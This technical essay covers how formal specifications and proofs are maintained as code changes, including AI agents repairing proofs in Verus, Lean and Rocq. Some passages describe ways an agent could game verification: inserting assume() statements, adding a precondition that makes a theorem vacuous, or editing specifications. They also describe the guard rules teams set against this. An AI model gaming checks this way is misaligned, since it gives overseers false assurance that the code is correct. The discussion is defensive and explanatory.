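Amazon's s2n is an open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Among the parts that engineers verified is HMAC, which computes a short tag from a secret key and a message, so that the recipient can tell whether anyone has altered the message:

```
HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))
```

Here H is a hash function, K is the key (adjusted to a standard length), opad and ipad are fixed constants, and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive or. The formula allows exactly one answer for each key and message, so no specification of the result could be more detailed, yet the formula hardly ever changes. When the engineers described their proof in 2018, the standard had been updated once since 2002, and that update did not affect what the function computes.

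Programmers changed a lower-level specification more often. Messages arrive over a network in pieces, so s2n has one function that starts the computation, one that adds a piece of the message, and one that produces the tag. The engineers wrote an incremental specification to match, and proved that it agrees with the formula however the message is divided:

```
HMAC(K, m1 ‖ m2 ‖ … ‖ mn) = final(update(… update(init(K), m1) …, mn))
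```

This version of the specification contains details of s2n's interface and data. When the code changed, a typical repair was to add a new field to the specification.

From November 2016 the proofs ran automatically on every proposed change to s2n. In roughly the first year they ran 956 times, and engineers had to update them by hand three times, each time before code review was finished. Many of the changes did not touch the verified code, so these figures don't show how often a change to that code required a proof update. To keep the runs short, the engineers checked only a sample of message sizes, chosen to exercise every branch, so these runs did not amount to a full proof.

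The proofs needed few repairs partly because they left some behavior unchecked. Developers often add fields to s2n's data structures, for example for logging. The proofs show that the code handles such a field without memory errors and that the field does not affect the result, but they don't restrict what the code stores there. If a programmer accidentally copied a secret into a logging field, the proofs would still pass. The engineers planned an optional strict mode to catch this, but it would also reject harmless fields, so it would need a person's attention more often.

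Amazon's larger cryptographic library, AWS-LC, has a similar record. Peng (2024), in *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*, counts around 16 proof fixes among 616 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in 2023, or about 2.6%. Nobody can merge a change until all the proofs pass. Meanwhile, the code beneath the specifications changed a great deal as engineers brought in faster, verified assembly routines for arithmetic on large numbers. These sped up RSA signatures by 30 to 80% on one of Amazon's processors and nearly doubled the speed of a widely used elliptic-curve operation. The mathematical definitions of these functions stayed the same.

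Standards do get new versions. The s2n handshake proof follows TLS 1.2, and the internet's standards body published TLS 1.3 in 2018. Because 1.2 remained in use, anyone verifying a 1.3 handshake had to write another specification alongside the old one. Microsoft's engineers make such work easier to review by keeping their formal specifications close to the published standards. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that when a standard describes a loop or an array update, the Lean specification does the same. A reviewer can then compare the two and find the lines a new edition affects.

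### CompCert and the C language

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the compiled program does only what the C program allows. The specification therefore includes a formal semantics of C, which defines what each construct in the language means. C has a published standard, as HMAC does, but CompCert's developers have revised their formal definitions repeatedly. Some revisions were needed to support new hardware, because the theorem requires a model of each supported processor's assembly language. CompCert's release history records ports to RISC-V in 2017 and 64-bit Arm in 2019.

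The move to 64-bit machines also changed CompCert's specification of C. The C standard lets each implementation choose the sizes of types, within limits. Up to version 2, `long` and pointers both had 32 bits in CompCert. According to NewReleases' *Release 3.0* (2017), a copy of the release notes, the developers added two models alongside this one, one with 64 bits for both and one with 64-bit pointers and a 32-bit `long`. The correct output of a program that prints the size of a `long` now depends on the target.

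Other revisions corrected mistakes or omissions. In 2021, as NewReleases' *Release 3.10* (2021) records, the developers changed the model of RISC-V because some built-in operations overwrite a register that the model had left intact. In version 3.14 they changed the meaning of C itself, for programs like this one:

```
p = malloc(0);
free(p);
```

The C standard permits a program to request a block of zero bytes and then release it, but CompCert's semantics once gave no meaning to the release. CompCert's theorem covers only programs whose behaviour is defined, so it guaranteed nothing for a program that did this. NewReleases lists the correction under conformance to the standard, which had not changed on this point. Anyone using the old semantics to prove a C program safe would also have failed on this harmless code, so even a safety property can need revision when the language's definition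 changes.

CompCert also provides a direct example of developers choosing to specify more. Built-in functions are operations, such as square root, that the compiler can turn into a single instruction. The semantics used to treat a call to one as communication with the outside world, with an unpredictable result. That needed no upkeep, but it prevented the compiler from computing the square root of 4 in advance. NewReleases' *Release 3.6* (2019) describes how the developers gave a few of these functions a formal meaning and extended two optimisations to use it. They have since had to define more of them, including some specific to one processor family, according to NewReleases' *Release 3.8* (2020).

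### Amazon's authorization engine and Cedar

A company's own product has no outside standard. Amazon's cloud services ask an authorization engine more than a billion times per second whether to allow a request. The engine decides by reading policies, the access rules that customers write. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe four years of work to replace it with a verified version, which Amazon deployed in 2024. The new engine has 2,751 lines of implementation and 11,570 lines of specification and proof. In simplified form, the top of the specification is short:

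```
if some matching rule denies the request:    explicit deny
else if some matching rule allows it:        allow
else:                                        implicit deny
```

The detail in an authorization specification lies in its definition of "matching", which covers wildcards, dates and how to compare text. New features tend to change that definition. *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization* (McLaughlin, 2022) gives the example of an operator that ignores dashes when it compares two strings, so that "A-B-C" matches "ABC". An engineer adds the operator to the specification, proves theorems about it, writes the code, and proves that the code meets the new specification.

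Customers' existing policies must keep working in the meantime. McLaughlin considers adding "OR" to the policy language. It would let customers write shorter policies, but a mistake could lock people out or let them in. Engineers can prevent that by proving something like this:

```
for every policy p that does not use OR, and every request r:
    evaluate_new(p, r) = evaluate_old(p, r)
```

The statement compares two versions of the specification and doesn't mention the code. It partly solves the problem that a proof checker cannot confirm whether a revision is right. The proof fails if an engineer accidentally changes the result for any existing policy while adding OR, but someone still has to judge whether the meaning chosen for OR is what customers want.

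By contrast, Cedar, the access-rule language in the earlier example of reused usernames, has an executable Lean model as its specification. Its developers do not prove that the Rust production code matches the model. Instead, they run both on millions of the same random inputs and look for differences. In 2024, the model had 1,673 lines, its proofs 5,714 and the production code 15,693, according to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024).

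Because the model covers nearly the whole language, adding a feature to the language means adding to the model. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) measured three such features. The right-hand columns show what each feature then required in SymCert, a set of verified tools that answer questions about policies, such as whether two sets of rules allow the same requests.

| New feature | Lines added to Cedar's model and proofs | Person-days | Lines added to SymCert | Person-days |
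|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types with a fixed list of members | 107 | 3 | 22 | A few minutes |
| Dates and times | 950 | 26 | 2,537 | 8 |
| Tags on users and resources | 367 | 1 | 1,261 | 4 |

Dates and times took by far the longest. Modeling them took 26 days, and the team had to resolve ambiguities in the written proposal before they could finish. The 26 days also include updating definitions and proofs, so they don't show how long the decisions took. Extending SymCert took only 8 days, although it required more than twice as many lines and the developer was new to Lean. For tags, extending SymCert took longer than the model, because the new rules were simple and more of the work was in the proofs. Torlak estimated the days from commit activity or logged hours, so small differences mean little.

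Some revisions remove a feature. An early version of Cedar could report the size of a string, which can be measured in several ways. The word "café" has four characters but usually takes five bytes to store, and some emoji combine several codes into one visible symbol. The model and the Rust code used different units, so the random tests failed. Disselkoen and colleagues write that the team dropped the feature after agreeing that it would confuse users more than help them.

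### Raft and its 90 invariants

In some systems the top-level theorem stays the same and almost all the maintenance happens underneath it. The Raft protocol keeps copies of a service on several servers consistent, even when servers crash or the network loses messages. In *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, Woos, Wilcox and colleagues wrote a version in Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems, and proved that it is linearizable, meaning that clients cannot tell it from a single server. Linearizability requires that each history of requests and replies can be reordered into a sequence that one server could have produced, without moving a request ahead of any reply that came before it. If a client stores "hello" under x and receives confirmation, a client who then asks for x must get "hello", unless somebody has since replaced it.

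The theorem holds for any deterministic service that Raft replicates, so programmers can add commands to the service without changing the theorem. It also leaves out how Raft works, such as how servers elect a leader or number their log entries. Those details appear in 90 invariants. The program has 530 lines and the proof about 50,000.

At first the team spent most of its time reworking proofs. While they were proving their first invariant, one change of plan meant updating nearly every line they had written. *Proofs Should Repair Themselves*, an essay from the verification tools company Galois, gives a general reason for such rework. Proofs mix fundamental properties, which correct behaviour requires, with accidental ones, which reflect how the code is arranged, so rearranging the code breaks both.

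Woos and colleagues responded by keeping accidental facts out of as many proofs as possible. When a proof depended on a routine's behavior, they used a short lemma, such as "the timeout handler never changes the log", instead of the routine's code. The handler's author could then rewrite it without breaking those proofs, as long as the lemma remained true. They also proved most invariants separately for each step of a handler, so that the proofs did not depend on the order of the steps. This required showing that an invariant holds in some intermediate states that the running system never reaches, which is more than the theorem needs.

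This paid off after they had finished the proof. The leader executed requests before it updated the record of which ones were ready, so clients waited longer than necessary for replies. The remedy was to swap two calls:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| `executeEntries()` | `leaderHeartbeat()` |
| `leaderHeartbeat()` | `executeEntries()` |

About 85 invariants concerned only Raft's internal state. Woos and colleagues repaired these in about three hours by updating one file, the one that proves the steps can validly be taken separately. The other five invariants connected internal state to the messages that clients see, and their proofs depended on the order of the steps. They took about as long to repair as the 85, though their proofs were roughly a tenth of the length. Woos and colleagues acknowledge that this change was close to a best case for their method, and that they wanted to make it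 partly because they knew the proofs would be easy to update.

The record is also limited because the verified version leaves out features that real deployments need, such as adding servers while the system runs and discarding old parts of the log. Supporting these features presumably wouldn't require rewording linearizability, because clients shouldn't notice them, but it might require rewording many of the invariants. Similarly, adding reply capabilities to seL4 took a person-year, mainly because of the invariants they disturbed.

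### Detail and the pace of change

HMAC's specification and Cedar's model are both about as detailed as they can be, since each determines the answer for every input it covers. Yet HMAC's specification has barely changed in two decades, while Cedar's model changes with each new language feature. The amount of detail determines which changes force an edit, but the number of such changes depends on who decides what the software should do. Many companies' programs have to compute identical HMAC tags, which gives the standard's publishers a strong reason not to change it. Cedar's developers can add a feature whenever their users need one.

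A team can reduce the work of maintaining a changing specification by proving more general theorems about it. Chakarov and colleagues proved 52 lemmas about the authorization engine's specification, including that a matching rule that denies a request always overrides any that allow it. Cedar has an equivalent theorem. Neither theorem involves dates or tags, so when those features are added, engineers have to re-prove the theorems but not reword them. Such theorems also help reviewers decide which changes to check most carefully. Adding a date format to the model is routine, but if someone has to reword "a deny overrides any allow" to make a feature fit, customers may lose a guarantee they rely on.

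Simplifying a specification to save work is riskier than making it more general. Chakarov and colleagues dropped milliseconds from dates and times to simplify the specification and proofs, reasoning that a new policy takes seconds to spread through the cloud anyway. But the simplified specification still required one definite answer to every request, and sometimes that answer was wrong. The old engine kept the milliseconds, so some decisions differed when the team ran the old and new engines side by side on live requests. The team found seven kinds of mismatch, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification rather than by the proofs or tools. They corrected each one, and the final version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests before Amazon switched over.

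## What AI systems now do when a proof breaks

When a change to s2n broke its proofs, an engineer had to work out why and update them by hand. AI agents now do much of this work. But most published results are about proving code for the first time, and there is much less evidence about what happens when that code later changes.

### The repair loop

Suppose a programmer speeds up `read` in the document store. The old version went through a document's sharing list from start to end. The new one uses binary search, which looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the reader's number, and repeats. S stays the same. With an agent, the repair might go like this:

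1. The programmer submits the change and the build server runs the checker. It rejects the proof of `read` and reports the goal it could not establish, that binary search finds u exactly when u ∈ shared(d).
2. A program around the model collects the definitions this goal depends on, along with lemmas that might help, and sends them to the model with the error.
3. The model proposes a lemma: binary search on a sorted list finds a number exactly when the list contains it. The checker accepts the lemma but still rejects `read`, because nothing shows that sharing lists are sorted.
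4. The model adds an invariant that every sharing list is sorted. The proof of `read` passes, but the proof of `share` now fails, because `share` puts each new number at the end of the list.
5. The model changes `share` to insert the number in its proper place. It also adds a line to the proof of `delete_user`, since removing a number from a sorted list leaves the list sorted. The checker accepts everything, and a person reviews the edits.

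The failure in step 4 exposed a real bug. If a list holds 1007, 1041 and 1093 and `share` adds 1020 at the end, a search for 1020 starts at 1041, moves left and finds only 1007, so the colleague is wrongly denied access. The agent can fix this without asking the company, because the existing rule gives that colleague access. But when the team first added sharing, each possible fix to `delete_user` would have given the company a different product.

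The proof assumes that every list started out sorted, but the lists that the old code saved to disk may be out of order, and this mismatch produces no error message. Somebody has to sort the saved lists before the new version goes live.

The agent also needs limits on what it may edit. In Verus, a programmer can write `assume(...)` to make the verifier take a statement as true without proof, and a model trying to clear an error could do the same. In *VeruSAGE*, a study of agents that write proofs for Rust systems, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) told their agents not to use such shortcuts, change any existing precondition or postcondition, or touch the executable code. They also gave the agents a separate program that detects forbidden edits. Under those rules, the repair of `read` would have stopped at step 4, because the fix required a change to `share`. A team can let its agent edit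 code and still forbid it to edit S.

Asterinas, an operating-system kernel written in Rust, has used a loop of this kind on its memory-management module, CortenMM. *KVerus* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes how the tool of the same name gathers the material for step 2. It follows references from the function to be proved to other definitions, up to three levels deep. It also searches an index of lemmas. Many of the project's lemmas have no comments, so a language model first writes a short English description of each. KVerus generated 1,387 lines of proof, about a fifth of the module's total, and verified 23 functions that had no proof before. The kernel's developers reviewed and accepted the work. On benchmarks where proofs depend on several files, KVerus succeeded on 51% of the tasks, compared with 4.5% for a method that only prompted a model repeatedly.

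Researchers had tried to automate repair before language models could write proofs this well. Galois called for proofs that repair themselves, and Ringer and colleagues built tools for Coq, the proof assistant now named Rocq. Their PUMPKIN PATCH (2018) learns a patch from related changes to specifications and proofs, and PUMPKIN Pi (2021) carries proofs over when a programmer replaces a data type with an equivalent one. With Baldur, First and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite a whole proof in response to the checker's error, as Mandiga and Li (2026) recount in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*

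### Old proofs and new ones

An agent that repairs a proof starts with an old script that may still be mostly right and an error that points to what changed. An agent that writes a new proof has only the statement and the available lemmas. Repair is clearly easier when a new release of the prover renames one fact, since only one word of the script is wrong. After a redesign, the old script may follow an argument that no longer works, and the agent may do better to write a new proof. Both methods establish the theorem equally well, because the checker applies the same test wherever the script came from.

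Once proof scripts are easy to generate, a script is disposable if nobody has to read it and no other proof uses its contents. But large proofs contain statements that other proofs use. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can build whole verified repositories, describes an agent that verified a contract that maintains a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that summarises a long list in a single value. The agent had to prove 79 specifications and wrote 99 helper theorems, which contain 54.3% of the proof text. One required theorem says that two complete trees of the same height with the same leaves have the same root. Its proof is two lines long because the agent had already proved a 94-line induction that establishes five facts at once. The two-line proof is disposable, but the choice of those five facts is worth keeping, presumably because they are easier to prove together than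 apart.

Invariants are worth keeping too, since an agent would have to prove that every operation preserves any replacement. The practical rule would be to save the statements of invariants and shared lemmas and let agents regenerate their proof scripts.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a project that discarded the scripts on a large scale. Agents working in parallel rebuilt CompCert, the verified C compiler, in Lean within six weeks and closed all 4,908 proof obligations for compiling C to x86-64. Lean cannot import Rocq's definitions or theorems directly, so the agents had to reconstruct the compiler's code, the formal meaning of C and the theorem statements as well as the proofs. Each agent had its own modules, but their work still overlapped because a choice in a shared definition affects other agents' interfaces and proofs. The copied definitions also need more care than the proofs.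 If an agent had miscopied the rule about releasing a block of zero bytes, Lean might still have accepted every proof, but the theorem would have been about a slightly different C.

People still do more than review when a proof needs a new idea. In slides from June 2026, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, summarises how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references to data. The development came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days. Without AI, it was estimated to take five to six months, though nobody repeated the work to test that estimate. Claude repaired proofs, copied established patterns to new cases, and handled the routine cases of preservation. Sergey had to find the new proof strategies, and reasoning about function calls took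 two days.

### Success rates on existing systems

Yang and colleagues collected 849 tasks from eight verified Rust systems, including operating systems, a memory allocator and a storage system. For each task, they removed the proof from one function and kept everything the function depended on. The average file has 947 lines, more than half of them specification, and the average human proof has about 50 lines. The best combination of model and agent solved over 80% of the tasks, taking an average of 7.2 minutes each.

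Memorisation does not explain the result, because the developers of one system, Atmosphere, had not published their code when the experiments began, and the agent still succeeded on 83% of its 157 tasks. The agent also completed more than 90% of a separate set of 33 Atmosphere proofs that the developers had not yet finished. With the stronger Claude models of 2025, a general coding agent given a short prompt, Verus and its library did better than an elaborate system of specialised agents that supplied detailed advice about verification. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a tutorial for F*, another verification language, likewise dates the change to late 2025, when new models inside coding agents began to write programs and proofs of hundreds of thousands of lines.

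These tasks resemble repairing one proof after a change that broke it and left all the others intact. They are easier than such a repair in that the agent still has the statements of the helper lemmas, which a person has already shown to be sufficient, but harder in that the agent never sees the old proof script.

seL4's own proofs have been a harder test. They rely heavily on `wp`, the team's own tool for finding preconditions. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows two reasoning models attempting a theorem from the abstract specification's invariant proofs. Both recognised that it came from seL4, but neither could apply `wp` correctly. The scores have nevertheless risen:

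| System | seL4 theorems tested | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in the earlier benchmark Selene | 340 | 27.06% |
| AutoReal-Prover | 660, from all ten categories of proof | 51.67% |
| Neuro-symbolic search | The FVEL benchmark | Up to 77.6% |

The first two rows come from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. They trained a small model, which a team can run on its own machines, on about 200,000 explained steps from seL4's proofs. It writes each proof in one go without consulting Isabelle, so it has no repair loop. The system in the last row, described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, uses Isabelle's feedback. A model proposes one step at a time, and Isabelle's tools repair rejected steps, rank the resulting states and finish subgoals when the search stalls. The three tests used different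 sets of theorems, so comparing the rows gives only a rough measure of progress. Current frontier models would probably score higher than any of these results.

Zhang and colleagues hope that their method will reduce maintenance as the kernel changes, but they tested it on theorems that people had already proved, so every statement was certain to be true. After a real change, the broken statement may be false, as some preconditions were when the team added reply capabilities. An agent then has to recognise that no proof exists, and a benchmark of true statements doesn't test whether it can.

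### Changes that arrive in English

Many changes start as a bug report, with no formal goal for an agent to prove. To study such changes, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, built a formal specification, a corrected implementation and a proof for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects.

One report concerns the plotting library matplotlib, which cut off part of some histograms. The formal specification says what the bounds of the plot should be:

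- Every point lies inside the box.
- Each side of the box touches at least one point.

Without the second clause, a box a hundred times too large would satisfy the specification, and the histogram would shrink to a dot.

The verifiers cannot check ordinary Python directly, so each proof is about a version of the fix in Lean or another language that a verifier accepts. Functions that the fix calls but does not change are represented only by axioms, statements that the proof assumes are true. Ma and colleagues tested the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs, and they checked that each specification rejected the original buggy code. Other models then searched for correct code that the specification would reject and incorrect code that it would accept. None of these checks proves that the formal versions match the Python.

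The researchers then gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. Working from the English alone, it resolved 85.0% of them by the usual standard of passing hidden tests, but about a quarter of the patches that passed every test were still wrong on some input. When the researchers supplied the correct formal specification, the resolution rate rose to 95.1%. When the agent had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, it did no better than with the English alone.

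In the researchers' audit, 56% of the agent's specifications passed. Their breakdown shows that 92% of the specifications for unresolved tasks and 51% of those for resolved tasks failed. This implies a pass rate closer to 43%, so the two figures presumably cover different sets of specifications. The usual fault was that a specification constrained only part of the required behaviour, as the histogram specification would without its second clause.

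The rise from 85% to 95% is an estimate of how much a correct specification helps an agent make a change. It is an upper estimate for everyday work, because the researchers wrote their specifications while looking at the correct patch, which a maintainer doesn't have.

### Proofs of compiled programs

The largest AI-written proofs so far are about compiled programs. In October 2026, Anthropic's security researchers and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved safety properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) calls the first stage of the method turning tests into proofs. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and report any crash. Each test calls the library at some entry point, and the project turned that test into a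 theorem:

```
fuzz test:  for each input tried,      the program does not crash
theorem:    for every input < 64 MB,   the program exits normally
```

"Exits normally" also excludes memory errors and failed assertions. Nobody had to write a new specification for each library, because the fuzz tests already defined what should not happen. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's checker verified them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 entry points in single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a formal model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. They don't rule out bugs elsewhere in the libraries, and most computers don't have RISC-V processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar proof that AI models wrote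 with guidance from experts. It covers one complete Linux program on the much more common x86 processors.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes work that took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some theorems therefore apply to a corrected version of a library, so users benefit only after they install the corrections.

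Three weeks later Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, which it used to check whether Signal's own code protects messages as the written protocol is meant to. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report more than three million lines of Lean proof, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives the technical paper's figure as about 6.5 million. The proofs concern a small program, compiled for 64-bit Arm, that uses Signal's library to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. They cover confidentiality and authenticity, and they show that after an attacker steals a device's keys, earlier messages stay secret and the conversation later becomes safe again. They do not cover key generation. These theorems assume an attacker without a quantum computer. A separate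 proof, which treats the cryptography as perfect, covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum attacker.

The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the security specifications and the model of Arm's instructions. There are about 250 lines of generated proof for every trusted line. The agents flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review. To test whether the specifications were strong enough, the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each one violated a security theorem. This result comes closest to showing what would happen if a programmer later introduced a serious bug, although two known bugs are a small sample.

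Nobody is going to read six million lines of proof, let alone 180 million, so people have to rely on the checker, which can also have bugs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding weaknesses in Lean's own checker. The project published accounts of soundness bugs, which could let a false theorem through, on 1 and 24 August 2026. An agent that tries thousands of proofs could in principle hit such a bug by accident. Lean now includes four additional checkers, and a single command rechecks a project with all of them. Claude wrote one of these in Lean, under close supervision, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The Lean team then used AI to translate it to Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm, so a bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to affect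 both versions.

### The next commit

The large totals above are all for first proofs. When a library's maintainers release a new version, the theorem for each entry point can stay almost the same, since it still requires a normal exit, but the compiled program that the proof is about changes. If a programmer makes one function longer, the functions after it usually move to new addresses, and any proof that mentions the old addresses fails even though those functions have not changed. A new compiler version could alter nearly every instruction. How much an agent has to redo depends on whether the original proofs treated each function separately and referred to addresses by name, much as Woos and colleagues protected their Raft proofs from changes to individual handlers. Anthropic and Theorem needed only a few weeks for all 123 libraries, so even starting again might be practical for an important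 library, but probably not after every commit.

Mandiga and Li measured a smaller version of the problem. They rewrote 185 short Lean programs in ways that could not affect the results, which gave 458 variants, and had Lean prove that each variant behaved like the original. Then they checked whether the old proof still passed without any edits. One rewrite moves the body of a function into a helper:

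| Before | After |
|---|---|
| `lastDigit n = n % 10` | `helper n = n % 10` |
| | `lastDigit n = helper n` |

A typical proof begins by replacing `lastDigit` with its definition. After the rewrite, this step gives `helper n` instead of `n % 10`, and the next step has nothing to simplify. The programmer or an agent can fix this by telling Lean to expand `helper` as well.

When the researchers moved code into helpers, only 4.3% of the benchmark's human-written proofs still passed, compared with between 13% and 27% for three specialised proof-writing models. Editing a single name repaired 51 of 54 failed human proofs but only 58 of 85 failed model proofs. Both comparisons rest on very short programs, and the people who wrote the benchmark's proofs were not trying to make them last. The models could also prove only about 14 to 16% of the original tasks. Mandiga and Li caution that they measured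 how often proofs survive, not how much work it takes to maintain them.

Over six months, CortenMM's developers had to update its verification code eight times to keep up with new versions of Verus. When a recent version changed the rules for loops, engineers had to revise more than 400 lines of a benchmark of 150 small programs. Changes in Verus affect agents too, because a model may keep writing proofs in the style of an older release. KVerus therefore reads the current documentation before it writes a proof, and its developers can add a description of a recent change to Verus until the documentation covers it. Breaking updates reduced its success rate less than that of AutoVerus, an earlier tool.

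Liu and colleagues do not report how many hours the eight updates took or how much of that work KVerus did. They report that engineers shortened some generated proofs that passed but were too long to maintain comfortably. In other cases, KVerus could not find a proof because the specification was wrong, and a person had to correct the specification.

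## Revising a specification while an AI repairs the proofs

Proof repair and specification revision often overlap. A failed proof can show that the specification is wrong, and the agent repairing the proof can usually edit the specification too. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* gives the most detailed account of such a case. In it, Shengyi Wang of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute describes completing the proofs for CertiGC, a garbage collector, in spring 2026 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

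### A garbage collector gains mutable data

A garbage collector finds the objects that a program can still reach and reclaims the memory of the rest. CertiGC, which is written in C and verified in Rocq, divides memory into generations by age, because most objects are needed only briefly. To collect a young generation, it copies its live objects into an older one and redirects pointers to the copies. It finds the live objects by following pointers from the program's variables, called roots, and then from the copied objects. It does not search the older generations.

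The first proof covered only programs that never change an object after creating it. In such a program, a new object can point only to existing objects, so an older object never points to a younger one. The proof relied on this as an invariant.

Mutable data makes the invariant false. Suppose a program sets field k of an object x in generation 2 to point to an object y in generation 0. If no other pointer leads to y, a collector that skips generation 2 will miss y and reclaim memory the program still needs. The new version therefore keeps a remembered set for each generation. When a program stores a pointer from an older object to a younger one, a piece of code called a write barrier records the location, here (x, k), in the remembered set of generation 0. When the collector next collects generation 0, it treats every recorded location as an extra root.

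By late March 2026 people had built the remembered sets, specified the write barrier and verified the function that processes the recorded locations. They had not finished the proofs for collecting one generation, the outer loop, or the main theorem. That theorem guarantees that a collection moves objects without changing the structure of the memory reachable from the roots.

Codex started work on 22 April. It identified the condition that should replace the old invariant and wrote the first formal definition of it:

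```
old:  no pointer leads from an older generation to a younger one
new:  every pointer from an older generation to a younger one
      is recorded in the younger generation's remembered set
```

Wang checked the proposal against the collector's algorithm, the write barrier and the theorem that users needed, and judged it correct. He told Codex to replace the old invariant instead of keeping it as a hidden assumption. Much of the remaining work was proving that each operation preserves the new invariant. For example, the collector empties a generation's remembered set after collecting that generation. This is safe because the live objects have moved out, so no remaining pointer needs an entry in that set.

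Wang let Codex add or change lemmas freely but required it to discuss any new or changed definition. Codex also could not add a precondition to a C function's specification without concrete evidence that the program needed it. Definitions needed discussion because a bad one can change what the final theorem means while every proof passes, whereas a bad lemma either fails the proof checker or doesn't help with the next proof. These rules mattered early on, when the proof of the function that scans copied objects seemed to need a condition about free space. Wang had an overly strong condition removed and rejected further conditions on pointers and memory that the existing specifications did not justify.

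Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. On 1 May an audit compared the theorem's assumptions with the preconditions in the specification of the C code, and found that the preconditions still included the old invariant. It was part of the collector's top-level condition and had passed from there into the loop invariant and the preconditions for each generation. So the theorem about memory graphs covered mutable data, but the specification of the function that programs call still excluded it. Anyone verifying a program with mutable data would have had to prove a false statement before calling the collector. The obsolete condition came from the first proof, where it had been true, not from Codex. Wang's team removed it and merged the finished work on 3 May.

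The logs record 415 human prompts, 59.3 hours of Codex activity and 13,305 tool calls, of which 2,131 ran the proof checker. That is about one prompt for every nine minutes of activity, so Codex worked under close supervision. Of the prompts, 81 came in the last three days, after Rocq had accepted the theorem. This single case had no control and built on more than a year of human work, so the figures don't show how much time Codex saved.

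### How an added precondition weakens the guarantee

Keeping the old invariant would have made the proofs easier, for a general reason. Recall that `{P} code {Q}` means that Q holds afterwards if P held before, and let X be any extra condition:

```
{P} code {Q}          gives           {P and X} code {Q}
{P and X} code {Q}    does not give   {P} code {Q}
```

Adding an assumption X to a theorem gives the proof one more fact to use and fewer situations to cover. If X is never true, there are no situations to cover, so any conclusion Q can be proved and the theorem guarantees nothing. The checker is right to accept these proofs, because each one proves its theorem as stated.

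In the document store, the proof of `delete_user` failed in the case where the person being deleted was on a sharing list. An agent could make it pass by adding a one-line precondition that nobody has shared a document with that person, without changing the code, the postcondition or the invariant.

Whether anyone notices depends on what calls `delete_user`. If the administrators' page is also verified, its proof now fails, because it calls `delete_user` for anyone an administrator selects. The agent could then add the same precondition to the page. At the outer edge of the verified code, callers such as the account service are unverified, so they don't have to prove the precondition, and it becomes a false domain assumption. If an administrator deletes Ben, the code leaves his number on the lists, and the theorem does not apply. The leftover condition in CertiGC had also reached the outermost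 function.

Some repair tools may make such changes by design. *Event-B Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that repairs formal models written in Event-B. It can add or change invariants, change what an event does, or strengthen an event's guard, the condition under which the event may happen. Strengthening a guard is often right while people are still designing a model. If a model of a lift allows it to move with its doors open, the designer should add "the doors are closed" to the guard for moving. But an event whose guard is never true also preserves every invariant, so a passing proof doesn't show that the lift can still move.

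### Comparing an old contract with a new one

A reviewer has to decide whether an edited contract weakens anything that other code relies on. Part of this decision is mechanical. Call the old precondition and postcondition pre1 and post1, and the new ones pre2 and post2. The new contract is safe for existing users if both of these hold:

```
pre1              implies   pre2
pre1 and post2    implies   post1
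```

To see why, suppose a caller's proof relied on the old contract. That proof established pre1 before the call. The first implication then gives pre2, so the new contract applies and post2 holds when the routine returns. Since pre1 held before the call, the second implication gives post1, which the rest of the proof uses.

Three small revisions show how the test works:

| Revision | Does pre1 imply pre2? | Do pre1 and post2 imply post1? |
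|---|---|---|
| `get_owner` used to require that the document exists; now it accepts any document number and returns "none" if there is no such document | Yes | Yes, because old callers only ask about documents that exist |
| A search routine that accepted any list now requires a sorted one | No | Yes |
| The absolute-value contract loses the line `y == x \|\| y == -x` | Yes | No, because 0 becomes a permitted answer for every input |

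The `get_owner` case shows why pre1 appears in the second implication. The new postcondition alone does not guarantee an owner, since the answer may be "none", but it does for callers who satisfy the old precondition, pre1.

CertiGC's new invariant also passes. It requires every pointer from an older generation to a younger one to be recorded, which is trivially true when there are no such pointers. Programs without mutable data therefore meet it automatically, and the theorem's conclusion has not changed. This comparison leaves out the conditions on the remembered sets themselves, which the original collector did not have.

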